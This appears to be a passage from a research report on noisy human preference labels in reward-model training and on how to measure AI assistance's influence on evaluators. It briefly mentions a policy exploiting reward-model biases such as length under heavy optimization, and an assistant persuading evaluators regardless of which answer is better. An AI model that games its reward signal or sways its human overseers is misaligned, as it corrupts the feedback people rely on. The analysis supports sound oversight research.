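This near match doesn't prove that each pair has a true answer. It would also appear if nobody made mistakes and, on every pair, 83% of people firmly preferred one summary and 17% the other. Two people would still agree 72% of the time, and the majority of three people would still pick the more popular summary 92% of the time and match another person's choice 78% of the time, because the calculation is the same with "right" replaced by "popular". The sixth of labels that were errors in the first case would instead come from people who would be unhappy with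 the winner.

The researchers had trained the labelers to judge as they did, so some of the agreement between them may reflect shared conventions rather than independent judgment.

### What random errors do to the scores

Suppose people prefer output A with probability p, but random errors reverse a fraction s of all labels. The labels then favor A with probability 0.5 + (p − 0.5)(1 − 2s). As long as s is below a half, the more popular output still wins more often, but its lead shrinks. An output that 83% of labels favor before any errors has a Bradley-Terry lead of 1.6 points. Reversing 10% of labels cuts the lead to 1.2, and reversing 30% cuts it to 0.5. A reward model with unlimited data would still rank the outputs correctly, but smaller leads are harder to learn from limited data, so the model will make more mistakes.

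Wu, who ran the choice-blindness experiment, also reversed random labels in Anthropic's dataset of about 161,000 comparisons and trained two small reward models on the result. Reversing 16% of the labels halved DeBERTa's reward margin, which is how much higher a model scores the reply people chose than the one they rejected, on average. Halving the margin took 33% for Gemma-2, which has 2 billion parameters to DeBERTa's 86 million.

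For a pair with 83% support, the formula predicts that flipping 21% of the labels will halve the margin, even if the ranking is unharmed. Choosing the best of several outputs depends only on their ranking. The size of the scores matters more in reinforcement learning, where developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Halving the scores makes that penalty relatively stronger, but the developer can halve the penalty to compensate.

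Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the reward model picks the reply people chose, is a better guide to whether the ranking has changed. The table shows Wu's results for DeBERTa.

| Labels reversed | Fall in pairwise accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

With 10% of labels reversed, the reward model stopped matching the test label on about 6% of pairs and started matching it on about 5%, so the changes nearly cancel out. Some of these changes would probably have happened without any reversed labels, because two training runs on the same data rarely produce identical models.

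The measured fall in accuracy understates the damage because the test labels contain errors too. If each test label is right with probability q, the measured loss will be only 2q − 1 times the real loss. Crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers 63% of the time, which implies a q of about 0.75 if both groups were equally accurate. The measured loss would then be about half the real loss, and the real fall at 10% would be closer to two points than one.

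*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a larger fall on RewardBench, a test of reward models whose creators removed incorrectly labeled pairs by hand. Replacing half the training labels with arbitrary ones cut accuracy by 8.6 points, from 84.3% to 75.7%. An arbitrary choice between two outputs is right half the time, so this is roughly like reversing a quarter of the labels. Wu's results at 20% and 30% suggest that reversing a quarter would cut accuracy by about 3.5 points, or seven after correcting for the noisy test. The corrected estimate is close to 8.6, but the models and data were different, so the match is only suggestive.

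### Are errors on close pairs worse?

Wu also reversed labels selectively. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models and changed DeBERTa's preference on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins left the signal largely intact and changed DeBERTa's preference on 23% of test pairs. Evaluators are least consistent on close pairs, so Wu concludes that experiments with random noise may understate the harm from unstable labels.

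This result is surprising, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts the opposite. If 52% of people favor an output, reversing their labels only lowers that share to 48%, but if 95% favor it, the share falls to 5%. Wu argues that close pairs drive most of a reward model's learning. That makes sense for correct labels, but a reversed label on a clear pair should change the model even more, because it contradicts a confident prediction. Wu doesn't explain which model's margins were used to sort the training pairs, so the result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

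Wu reversed every label on the close pairs, which consistently trains the model to prefer the less popular reply. Even if the result holds up, this is closer to a bias that all the evaluators share than to unstable preferences. An evaluator who can't decide between two replies will guess, and about half of those guesses will match the more popular answer.

Wu then tested whether the damaged reward models would choose worse replies. For each of 200 prompts, another model wrote 64 replies, the reward model picked the one it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the unaltered labels graded the choice. Picking the best of 64 gave a clear improvement with unaltered labels and none when Wu had reversed half of them. Yet even with half the labels reversed, the reward model's own scores for its picks rose as it had more replies to choose from. Random scores would rise too, since the highest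 of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer therefore can't judge a reward model by whether its own scores go up.

The grader in this test was trained on the same unverified human labels as the undamaged reward model, and in the same way, which gave that model an advantage. If those labels favor long replies, for instance, the grader will also score long replies as better.

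### How many labels are wrong already?

The dataset already contained errors before Wu reversed any labels. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels were wrong, based on the 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers. If the two groups were equally accurate, the simple model gives an error rate of about 25%. For crowdworkers to be wrong only 10–15% of the time, the researchers would have to be right only 66–69% of the time.

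*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in the same dataset are noisy, slightly more than the 37% that would follow if the researchers were always right. It also estimates under 4% for HelpSteer and 48% for SHP, another large preference dataset, which would make SHP's labels barely better than coin flips.

These estimates differ so much partly because researchers generally can't tell how noisy labels are from the noisy labels alone, as *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out. A minority label may be a mistake or reflect a different taste, and a different taste counts as noise only if the developer has decided which answer is right.

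### More labels per pair, or more pairs?

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between labeling more examples and labeling each example more times. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) illustrates this with 12,000 annotations, which could cover 12,000 examples once each or 4,000 examples three times each.

As a rule of thumb, a label that is right with probability q carries about (2q − 1)² as much information as a perfect one. A label that is 83% accurate therefore carries 0.44 as much, so three of them on different pairs carry about as much information as 1.3 perfect labels. Three on the same pair, combined by majority vote, are 92% accurate and carry only as much as 0.72 of a perfect label. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to get as many comparisons as possible. They found that each doubling of the training data raised their reward model's accuracy by about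 1.1 percentage points.

Voting also makes a pair look less close than it is. If a developer trains only on majority votes of three labels, an output with 83% support will appear to have 92%, and its lead will appear to be 2.5 points instead of 1.6. Keeping all three labels avoids this.

Repeated labels are more useful in a test set, where errors hide real differences between models, and for measuring how noisy the data is. Stiennon and colleagues gave each labeler about 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool, which let them monitor agreement without paying for three labels on every question.

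### Should developers remove doubtful labels?

Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter the data generally hurt the reward model's accuracy. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing workers who agreed less with others didn't help either. The rule of thumb suggests this is because even a label that is right only 60% of the time has some value, 4% of a perfect label's. They did filter the validation set they used to choose between reward models, keeping only labels confident enough to match the researchers' own choices about 80% of the time.

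*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), a newer comparison, is more favorable to filtering. It tested 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets and used the cleaned data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The table shows how another reward model scored the resulting replies.

| Treatment of doubtful labels | Anthropic's data | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
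|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most of six reward models reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those labels instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove only labels that all six reject | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

Removing the labels that conflicted with most of the reward models' predictions gave the best average score on every dataset. On three datasets, reversing these labels was worse than leaving them unchanged. This would be expected if many of them belong to close pairs, where the opposite label is no more reliable.

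There are two reasons for caution. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the labels that all six models rejected nearly halved the score, while removing a larger set that included them raised it by a third. Label quality can't easily explain both results, so scores may vary a lot between training runs. Also, AI models did both the filtering and the grading, so the filter may simply have removed human labels that differ from those AI models would give.

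Another option is to keep doubtful labels but correct for how likely each one is to be wrong. Pan and colleagues estimate a separate error rate for every item, using a small set of labels they assume are correct. They reversed labels in three datasets, more often on some items than others, and held back 5% of the original labels as the clean set. On HelpSteer, the reward model explained 34% of the variation in the true labels with item-by-item correction and 10% with a single error rate for all items. Without correction, it did worse than always guessing the average. The gains on the other two datasets were smaller.

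Pan and colleagues simulated the reversals and treated the datasets' original labels as the truth. In a real project, someone has to produce the clean labels. If trusted experts do it, the correction will remove mistakes but also pull everyone else's labels toward the experts' tastes.

### Does high agreement make better training data?

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used OpenAI's summary comparisons to build four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. One had the highest agreement between labelers, one had the lowest, one matched the original data's mix of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on other randomly chosen comparisons.

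The mixed set produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced the least accurate. On some low-agreement pairs, evaluators split evenly, with 11 choosing each summary, so a label would be almost useless for telling which was better. High-agreement pairs have reliable labels, but a model trained on them may learn only obvious differences. The reward models' scores for news summaries fit this explanation. The high-agreement model came closest to experts' ratings of factual consistency, while the mixed model came closest on coherence and relevance, which are harder to judge.

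Developers can get most of the benefit without selecting pairs by agreement, as long as they keep the hard pairs. The random sample had nearly the same range of agreement as the mixed one, and the two worked about equally well for training a summarizer.

### Old labels and unstable people

If evaluators' preferences shift during a project, the old labels accurately record preferences that people no longer hold. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) gives older labels less weight in DPO. In most of its language-model tests, a label lost 5% of its weight with each time step, so a label 14 steps old counted about half as much as a new one.

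They tested this on simulated drift over 100 steps. In some tests, one reward model supplied the labels up to a certain step and another supplied the rest. In others, the labels moved gradually from survey answers in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting improved accuracy on current preferences by nearly 10 percentage points in the country tests, and by as much as 20 when nearly all the preferences reversed late in the project, leaving few new labels to learn from. When preferences didn't change, discounting did no harm.

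Human evaluators may not change nearly this much. In the kidney studies, which lasted up to two weeks, most of the variation looked like noise rather than lasting change. Discounting older labels could also make things worse if recent labels differ because evaluators are tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that developers should reweight labels when evaluators have changed their views and use noise-resistant training when their answers just vary. To choose between these methods, developers need to know why the answers differ.

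Keswani and colleagues also measured how instability affects prediction. They compared 153 people whose answers and decision rules were both relatively unstable with 147 who were relatively stable on both. Neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points. The paper describes these gaps as increases of "5-16%", but they are differences in percentage points, not relative increases.

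Some of the gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, even a perfect model of their preferences will be wrong 20% of the time. The comparison is also partly circular, because Keswani and colleagues grouped people by how consistently simple models could predict their choices. The smaller gap for GPT-2 is no reason to prefer pooled data, since GPT-2 made more errors on every group.

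### Why averaging doesn't remove a shared bias

Raters' individual errors partly cancel when averaged, so using four times as many raters halves the typical error, but averaging doesn't reduce a bias that the raters share.

Adding evaluators to a majority vote can make the result worse on pairs where they share a bad habit. Suppose each evaluator is right 83% of the time on most pairs, but wrong 83% of the time on a tenth of them because of a shared habit, such as trusting the longer answer.

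| People voting on each pair | Right on ordinary pairs | Right on pairs where the habit misleads | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 17% | 77% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | 84% |
| 9 | 99% | 1% | 89% |

Overall accuracy rises toward 90% but cannot exceed it. Two evaluators agree 72% of the time on both kinds of pair, so measuring agreement would not reveal the problem. OpenAI's first summarization project may have had a similar bias, because its labelers consistently preferred summaries that copied sentences from the post.

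A reward model learns a shared bias as if it were a real preference, and it may exaggerate the bias. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits to improve summaries. Other people preferred the edited version to the original 84% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 83% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

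Random errors can add to this kind of bias. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when Wu reversed 30% of them. As the real signal weakened, the reward model relied more on length.

Training a language model against the reward model then magnifies the reward model's errors. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized their summarizer lightly, people liked its summaries more, but with heavier optimization people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. They attribute this to the reward model's limited size and training data rather than to shared bias, but a summarizer could exploit a preference for longer summaries in the same way. Tests like the one with shortened summaries can catch such a bias before this training begins, if developers already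 suspect it.

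## How can an effect of AI assistance be told from ordinary variation?

If every evaluator reads the same misleading critique, they may come to share a bias that averaging won't remove. Developers who use AI assistance therefore need to know how far it changes people's judgments. Counting the answers people change between judging once alone and once with help isn't enough, because people also change many answers without help. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, failed to repeat 32% of their preferences. If evaluators changed 42% of their answers after reading a model's critiques, but would have changed 32% anyway, crediting the critiques with all 42% could overstate their effect fourfold.

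### What a before-and-after count leaves out

In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (Wang, Karwankar and colleagues, 2026), 18 people collected posts from X on topics they chose, such as cricket or mental health. Each person labeled about 29 posts as related or unrelated to the topic, then saw a GPT model's labels and could revise their own. On average, they changed 16% of the labels that conflicted with the model's. Wang and colleagues present this figure only as a description of what people did. It can't measure the model's influence, because nobody reviewed their labels without seeing the model's.

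The 32% from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would be the wrong baseline here. Those participants judged each pair afresh, while Wang and colleagues' participants could see their earlier labels and only had to leave them unchanged to be consistent. Without the model's labels, Wang and colleagues' participants might have changed almost none of their own labels.

The 16% also covers only changes toward the model's labels, because with two possible labels, anyone who changes one that conflicts with the model's ends up agreeing with it. But the published figures for each participant are consistent with a total of 44 changes toward the model's labels and none away from them. If people had been changing labels at random, some of the roughly 200 labels that already matched would have changed too. The model therefore probably had some influence, although people may have reread only the posts where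 it disagreed with them, and a second look at any post might prompt a few changes. Two participants made 23 of the 44 changes and six made none, so the average doesn't describe a typical person well.

### A control group that judges twice

A better design assigns evaluators at random to two groups. Everyone first judges the same pairs alone. After the same delay, one group judges them again with help and the control group judges them again without it. The effect of the help is then the excess change rate:

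excess change rate = share of answers changed with help − share of answers changed without help

If the assisted group changes 42% of its answers and the control group changes 32%, the difference is 10 percentage points, which is less than a quarter of the assisted group's changes.

The assisted and unaided groups should work during the same period, because evaluators can improve or tire. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested an AI fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind in several waves, using the same pool of raters. The accuracy of raters working alone rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third. Anyone who compared assisted raters in the third wave with unaided raters in the first would have credited the assistant with the benefits of practice. Jain and colleagues mostly avoided this by running a new unaided group in each of the three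 main waves. One follow-up experiment had no unaided group, so they compared its assisted raters with unaided raters from the first wave, and some of the assistant's apparent benefit there may have come from practice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions alter raters' state and therefore their labels. A control group working under the same conditions would be affected in the same way, unless the help itself made the work more or less tiring.

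A third group could read a neutral text about as long as the critique, such as a summary of both answers. Even an irrelevant remark about one system swayed crowdworkers in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, so a critique might change evaluators' preferences just by drawing attention to one answer.

Effort also affects whether people accept an assistant's suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI-suggested figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions. They accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. A form should therefore make following the assistant as easy as ignoring it. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show how people would have done without them.

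Beck and colleagues also surveyed participants' attitudes to AI a week in advance, and these predicted performance better than demographics did. People who favored automation accepted more wrong suggestions. If evaluators could choose whether to use the assistant, these people would probably choose it more often, and comparing users with non-users would mix the effect of their attitudes with the effect of the assistant.

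Asking people whether the help changed their minds would be easier, but their answers may not be reliable. Wu's participants didn't report most of the swaps in the choice-blindness experiment, and many wrote reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

### How many evaluators does the comparison need?

Let p₁ and p₂ be the change rates without and with help. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about this many repeated comparisons:

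n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 32% to 42%, n is 362 comparisons per group. This assumes that the comparisons are independent, but some people change their answers more readily than others. If each person repeats m comparisons and the correlation between one person's results is ρ, n has to be multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 15 comparisons per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.4, so each group needs about 870 comparisons, or 58 people. Detecting a 5-point excess would take about 227 people per group.

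The correlation of 0.1 is a guess until someone measures it. Beck and colleagues estimated a design effect of 1.25 from earlier annotations of similar tables. With that design effect, 31 people per group would be enough to detect the 10-point excess. But personal habits can affect choosing the better of two replies more than reading a number from a table, so using their estimate for preferences would be risky.

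Researchers can save money by giving each person help on a random half of their repeated pairs. Each person then serves as their own control, so differences in how often people change their preferences mostly cancel. However, people may learn from a critique of one pair to look for the same flaw in the next. That would raise the change rate on pairs without help and make the assistant's effect look smaller.

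Finding no significant excess doesn't show that the help is harmless. That requires an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how small an effect would be negligible and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. He and colleagues tested a language model as a panel member this way and established equivalence for movie ratings but not for judgments of political claims. Even if two groups with 362 independent comparisons each had changed exactly 32% of their answers, the test's 90% confidence interval for the excess would run from −5.7 to +5.7 points, too wide to rule out a 5-point effect.

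### Which way do the answers move?

The direction of the changes can reveal influence that the change rate misses. Suppose 50 answers change after people get help, 30 of them toward the answer the assistant favors and 20 away from it. McNemar's test compares the two numbers:

(30 − 20)² / (30 + 20) = 2.0

The statistic has to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level, so this result is compatible with chance. Fifty coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. A split of 35 to 15 would give a statistic of 8.0, which is strong evidence that people tend to change their answers toward the assistant's. If the true share of changes toward the assistant is 60%, a researcher needs about 194 changed answers for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and more if a few people make most of the changes.

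The test compares the changes with an even split because, without help or drift, evaluators are as likely to switch from A to B as from B to A. This is true even when A is much more popular. Someone who picks A 80% of the time will give A then B on 16% of repeats, and B then A on another 16%. Practice could upset this balance, so researchers should also check the direction of changes in the control group. This requires recording which answer the assistant would have favored, without showing it to that group.

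The direction of changes matters most when the excess change rate is zero. For example, evaluators might give their usual answer 80% of the time when alone but always follow the assistant when they have one. If the assistant favors their usual answer on 80% of pairs and the opposite answer on the rest, evaluators change 20% of their answers on the first kind of pair and 80% on the second, for an overall rate of 32%. They would change answers at the same rate without help, so the excess is zero even though the assistant determines every assisted answer. The only sign of this is that all the changes are toward the assistant's answer, compared with half of the changes in the control group.

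### Steadier answers or different ones?

AI assistance can make people more consistent without changing what they usually prefer, perhaps by pointing out an error they would otherwise notice only some of the time. It can also change their usual answer. The table shows what would happen to an evaluator who picks A 80% of the time without it.

| Effect of the help | Picks A with help | Answers changed between an unaided and an assisted judgment | Self-agreement with help |
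|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 32% | 68% |
| Less noise | 90% | 26% | 82% |
| More noise | 60% | 44% | 52% |
| A different usual answer | 20% | 68% | 68% |

Researchers need more than two judgments per person to tell an effect of AI assistance from ordinary variation. They need several unaided answers to find out what the person usually chooses, and at least two assisted answers to see whether the assistance made the person's choices more consistent.

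Even several unaided answers give an imperfect baseline. If an evaluator chooses A 80% of the time, the majority of three answers will be A 90% of the time, and the majority of five will be A 94% of the time. If a researcher treats the majority of three as the evaluator's usual answer, a fourth unaided answer will match it only 74% of the time, not 80%. Assisted answers that differ from the majority 26% of the time would then be no evidence of an effect. The right comparison is with a control group that gives a fourth unaided answer.

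### Separating error from change with three waves

When evaluators give ratings, researchers can also use correlations to separate inconsistency from lasting change. Valera's *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* explains a method for this that the sociologist David Heise published in 1969. The method treats each rating as a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from true scores, and true stability is the correlation between true scores at two times.

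With two waves of ratings, a correlation of 0.60 could mean that people are inconsistent or that their views have changed. A third wave helps because error lowers all three correlations by the same factor, while real changes accumulate and lower the correlation between the first and third waves further. Writing r₁₂ for the correlation between waves 1 and 2, and s₁₂ for the true stability between them:

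r₁₂ = reliability × s₁₂

r₂₃ = reliability × s₂₃

r₁₃ = reliability × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

If the correlation is 0.60 between adjacent waves and 0.54 between the first and third, reliability is 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.54, or 0.67. True stability between adjacent waves is 0.60 / 0.67, or 0.90, so most of the apparent change was measurement error. The formula also works when the amount of change differs between intervals. *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) works through a case with a reliability of 0.8 and stabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. The three correlations are then 0.64, 0.32 and 0.256, and the formula correctly returns 0.8.

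Valera applied Heise's method to 74 adults who took a knowledge test before a family-planning course, right after it and six months later. The correlation between the first two tests was only 0.59, which would suggest an unreliable test if nobody had learned anything in between. But the method gave estimates of 0.98 for reliability and 0.60 for true stability, as expected if the test was accurate and some people learned much more than others.

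The method assumes that reliability is the same in all three waves and that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. It also assumes that change between the second and third waves depends only on people's views at the second, not on their earlier ones. A later version by Wiley and Wiley allows reliability to vary across waves but assumes the amount of error is constant.

These assumptions can easily fail if evaluators remember their earlier ratings. Suppose evaluators' true scores never change, so every correlation should be 0.60, but evaluators remember some of their ratings from one wave to the next. If that raises the correlation between adjacent waves to 0.65, the formula gives a reliability of 0.70 and a true stability of 0.92. Fading memory then looks like a slight change of opinion. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* found that even minor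 violations of the assumption about how people change can bias the results badly.

The estimates can also vary widely from sample to sample, especially when true stability is low. With 100 ratings, a correlation of 0.54 has a margin of error of about 0.14. In the example above, a drop to 0.50, which is within that margin, would lower the estimate of true stability from 0.90 to 0.83. When Valera used the method on an environmental attitude scale with only 30 students, one stability estimate was above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

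Researchers studying AI help should collect all three waves of ratings without it. If evaluators got help in the third wave and it made their ratings less noisy, reliability would no longer be constant across waves. Researchers can use the three unaided waves to measure how much evaluators' views change on their own, then use a separate group that gets help to measure what it adds. If evaluators choose between two outputs, researchers would need a model designed for yes-or-no data.

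### Dividing the variation among people, items and occasions

Generalizability theory extends this idea to several sources of variation at once. A researcher first estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in ratings (a G-study), then calculates how reliable the results would be with different numbers of raters, items or occasions (a D-study).

If several evaluators each rate the same replies more than once, the variation might break down as in this invented example:

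| Source | Share of variation | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 40% | Some replies are better in most people's eyes |
| Evaluators | 10% | Some people rate everything more harshly |
| Evaluators × replies | 20% | Lasting differences in taste |
| Occasions and leftover error | 30% | The same person rates the same reply differently |

Whether four ratings of a reply should come from four people or from one depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the goal is to rank replies by general appeal, individual taste counts as error. Four people rating once each then give a reliability of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50/4), or 0.76, while one person rating four times gives only 0.59. If the goal is to measure what one person thinks, that person's taste is part of the answer, and the reliability of their four ratings is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30/4), or 0.89. A researcher who wants to know whether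 a critique changed someone's mind therefore needs repeated ratings from that person.

Many studies that use the theory can't make this split because each rater scores each item only once. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the method with simulated scores for 120 messages written by English learners. For the human raters, the variance was 0.871 between messages, 0.145 from differences in raters' harshness and 0.391 left over, giving a reliability of 0.69 for one rater and 0.87 for the average of three. The 0.391 mixes lasting disagreements about particular messages with one-off errors, and only repeat scoring could separate them. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared two human raters and seven AI raters on 120 essays in Chinese. They separated the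 effects of students, tasks and raters, but they didn't have raters score the same essay again either.

Researchers can treat AI assistance as another source of variation by having every evaluator rate some replies alone and some with the assistant. They could then see whether assistance shifts everyone's ratings or affects some evaluators more than others, and compare both effects with the ordinary inconsistency in ratings.

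But high reliability wouldn't show that the AI assistance was good. Kishore built a bias toward longer messages into the simulated AI scores, and the analysis counted it as real variation between messages because all the AI raters shared it. Evaluators who all follow the same assistant would look more reliable for the same reason.

### What studies of assistance have found

The main experiments on AI-assisted evaluation compare people who had help with different people who didn't. This is enough to measure the average effect of help, since both groups are equally inconsistent to begin with. But none of the studies below had an unaided group repeat its judgments, so they can't show how often help changed an individual's answer.

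At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested model-written critiques as an aid to judging summaries of stories and articles. Labelers listed a summary's flaws and rated it from 1 to 7, either without help or after seeing eight critiques. With the critiques, labelers found a flaw in 78% of model-written summaries, up from 54% without them, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9.

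All eight critiques were negative, so the lower ratings might reflect real flaws or just a longer list of complaints. To check, Saunders and colleagues also used summaries in which the writer had planted a flaw. Labelers found the planted flaw in 27% of cases without help and 45% with help, each with a standard error of five points. The writers judged 73% of the labelers' criticisms valid without help and 71% with it, so the extra criticisms were about as accurate as the ones people found on their own.

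The result for pairwise comparisons is less encouraging. Saunders and colleagues first tried to show that critiques helped one person match the combined judgment of five unaided people. Human-written critiques produced a significant improvement, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and within noise. The researchers dropped the experiment because detecting an effect required too much labeling. It would be worth repeating with a current model, because this task was the closest to ordinary RLHF labeling and models have improved greatly since then.

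Suggested labels had a far larger effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025). The researchers recruited 410 annotators to mark the themes in conversations about subjects such as vaccination, with five people per excerpt. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. The table shows how many of GPT-4's suggested labels the annotators also applied on the main dataset.

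| Annotators who applied the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Less noise alone can't explain the effect of the suggestions. Without suggestions, most annotators left out 60% of GPT-4's labels. If the suggestions had only made people more consistent in their usual answers, most would still have left those labels out. Instead, a majority accepted most of them, so the suggestions must have changed the usual answer in many cases. Some annotators may have overlooked a theme in a list of 20, in which case the suggestion worked as a reminder. Others may have accepted labels they would have rejected after careful thought.

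The suggestions also changed the findings. Unaided annotators found "basing decisions on data" in 4 of 200 excerpts, which made it one of the rarest reasons for getting vaccinated. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19. The suggestions made GPT-4 look better when it was tested against the annotators' labels. Its average F1 score, which combines how many of its labels are correct with how many of the correct labels it finds, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both tests. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but weren't faster.

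Jain and colleagues found smaller effects, and some that canceled out. They compared nine versions of their assistant with an unaided group, focusing on 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest. Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for raters who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations. No other version produced a significant improvement.

The other versions could still have influenced raters. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts as well, their accuracy rose from 71% to about 85% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but fell significantly on those it had judged wrongly. These gains and losses roughly offset each other, so a researcher looking only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the verdicts did little, even though they strongly affected raters' accuracy in both directions.

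By the third wave, raters had become more accurate on their own, and the search results and quotations no longer helped. Showing them the full output, including verdicts and confidence scores, made them significantly less accurate. An effect measured at the start of a labeling project may therefore not last until the end.

### Movement and improvement

Saunders and colleagues had planted some of the flaws, and Jain and colleagues had trusted labels for every sentence, so both teams could tell that assistance improved people's judgments. Neither check works for questions of taste. The excess change rate, McNemar's test and Heise's method show whether answers changed, by how much and in which direction, but not whether the new answers were better.

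Researchers can still learn something by having the assistant argue for A to a random half of the evaluators and for B to the other half. If both halves move toward A, the assistant may have pointed out something they care about when arguing for A. If each half moves toward the answer it heard argued for, the assistant is persuading people regardless of which answer is better, and if one is better, half the evaluators have been moved the wrong way. Showing both arguments to the same person might prevent this, but it may also remove the benefit of assistance. When Jain and colleagues gave raters opposing cases for each sentence, the raters were no more accurate than people working alone, even on sentences the AI had judged correctly.
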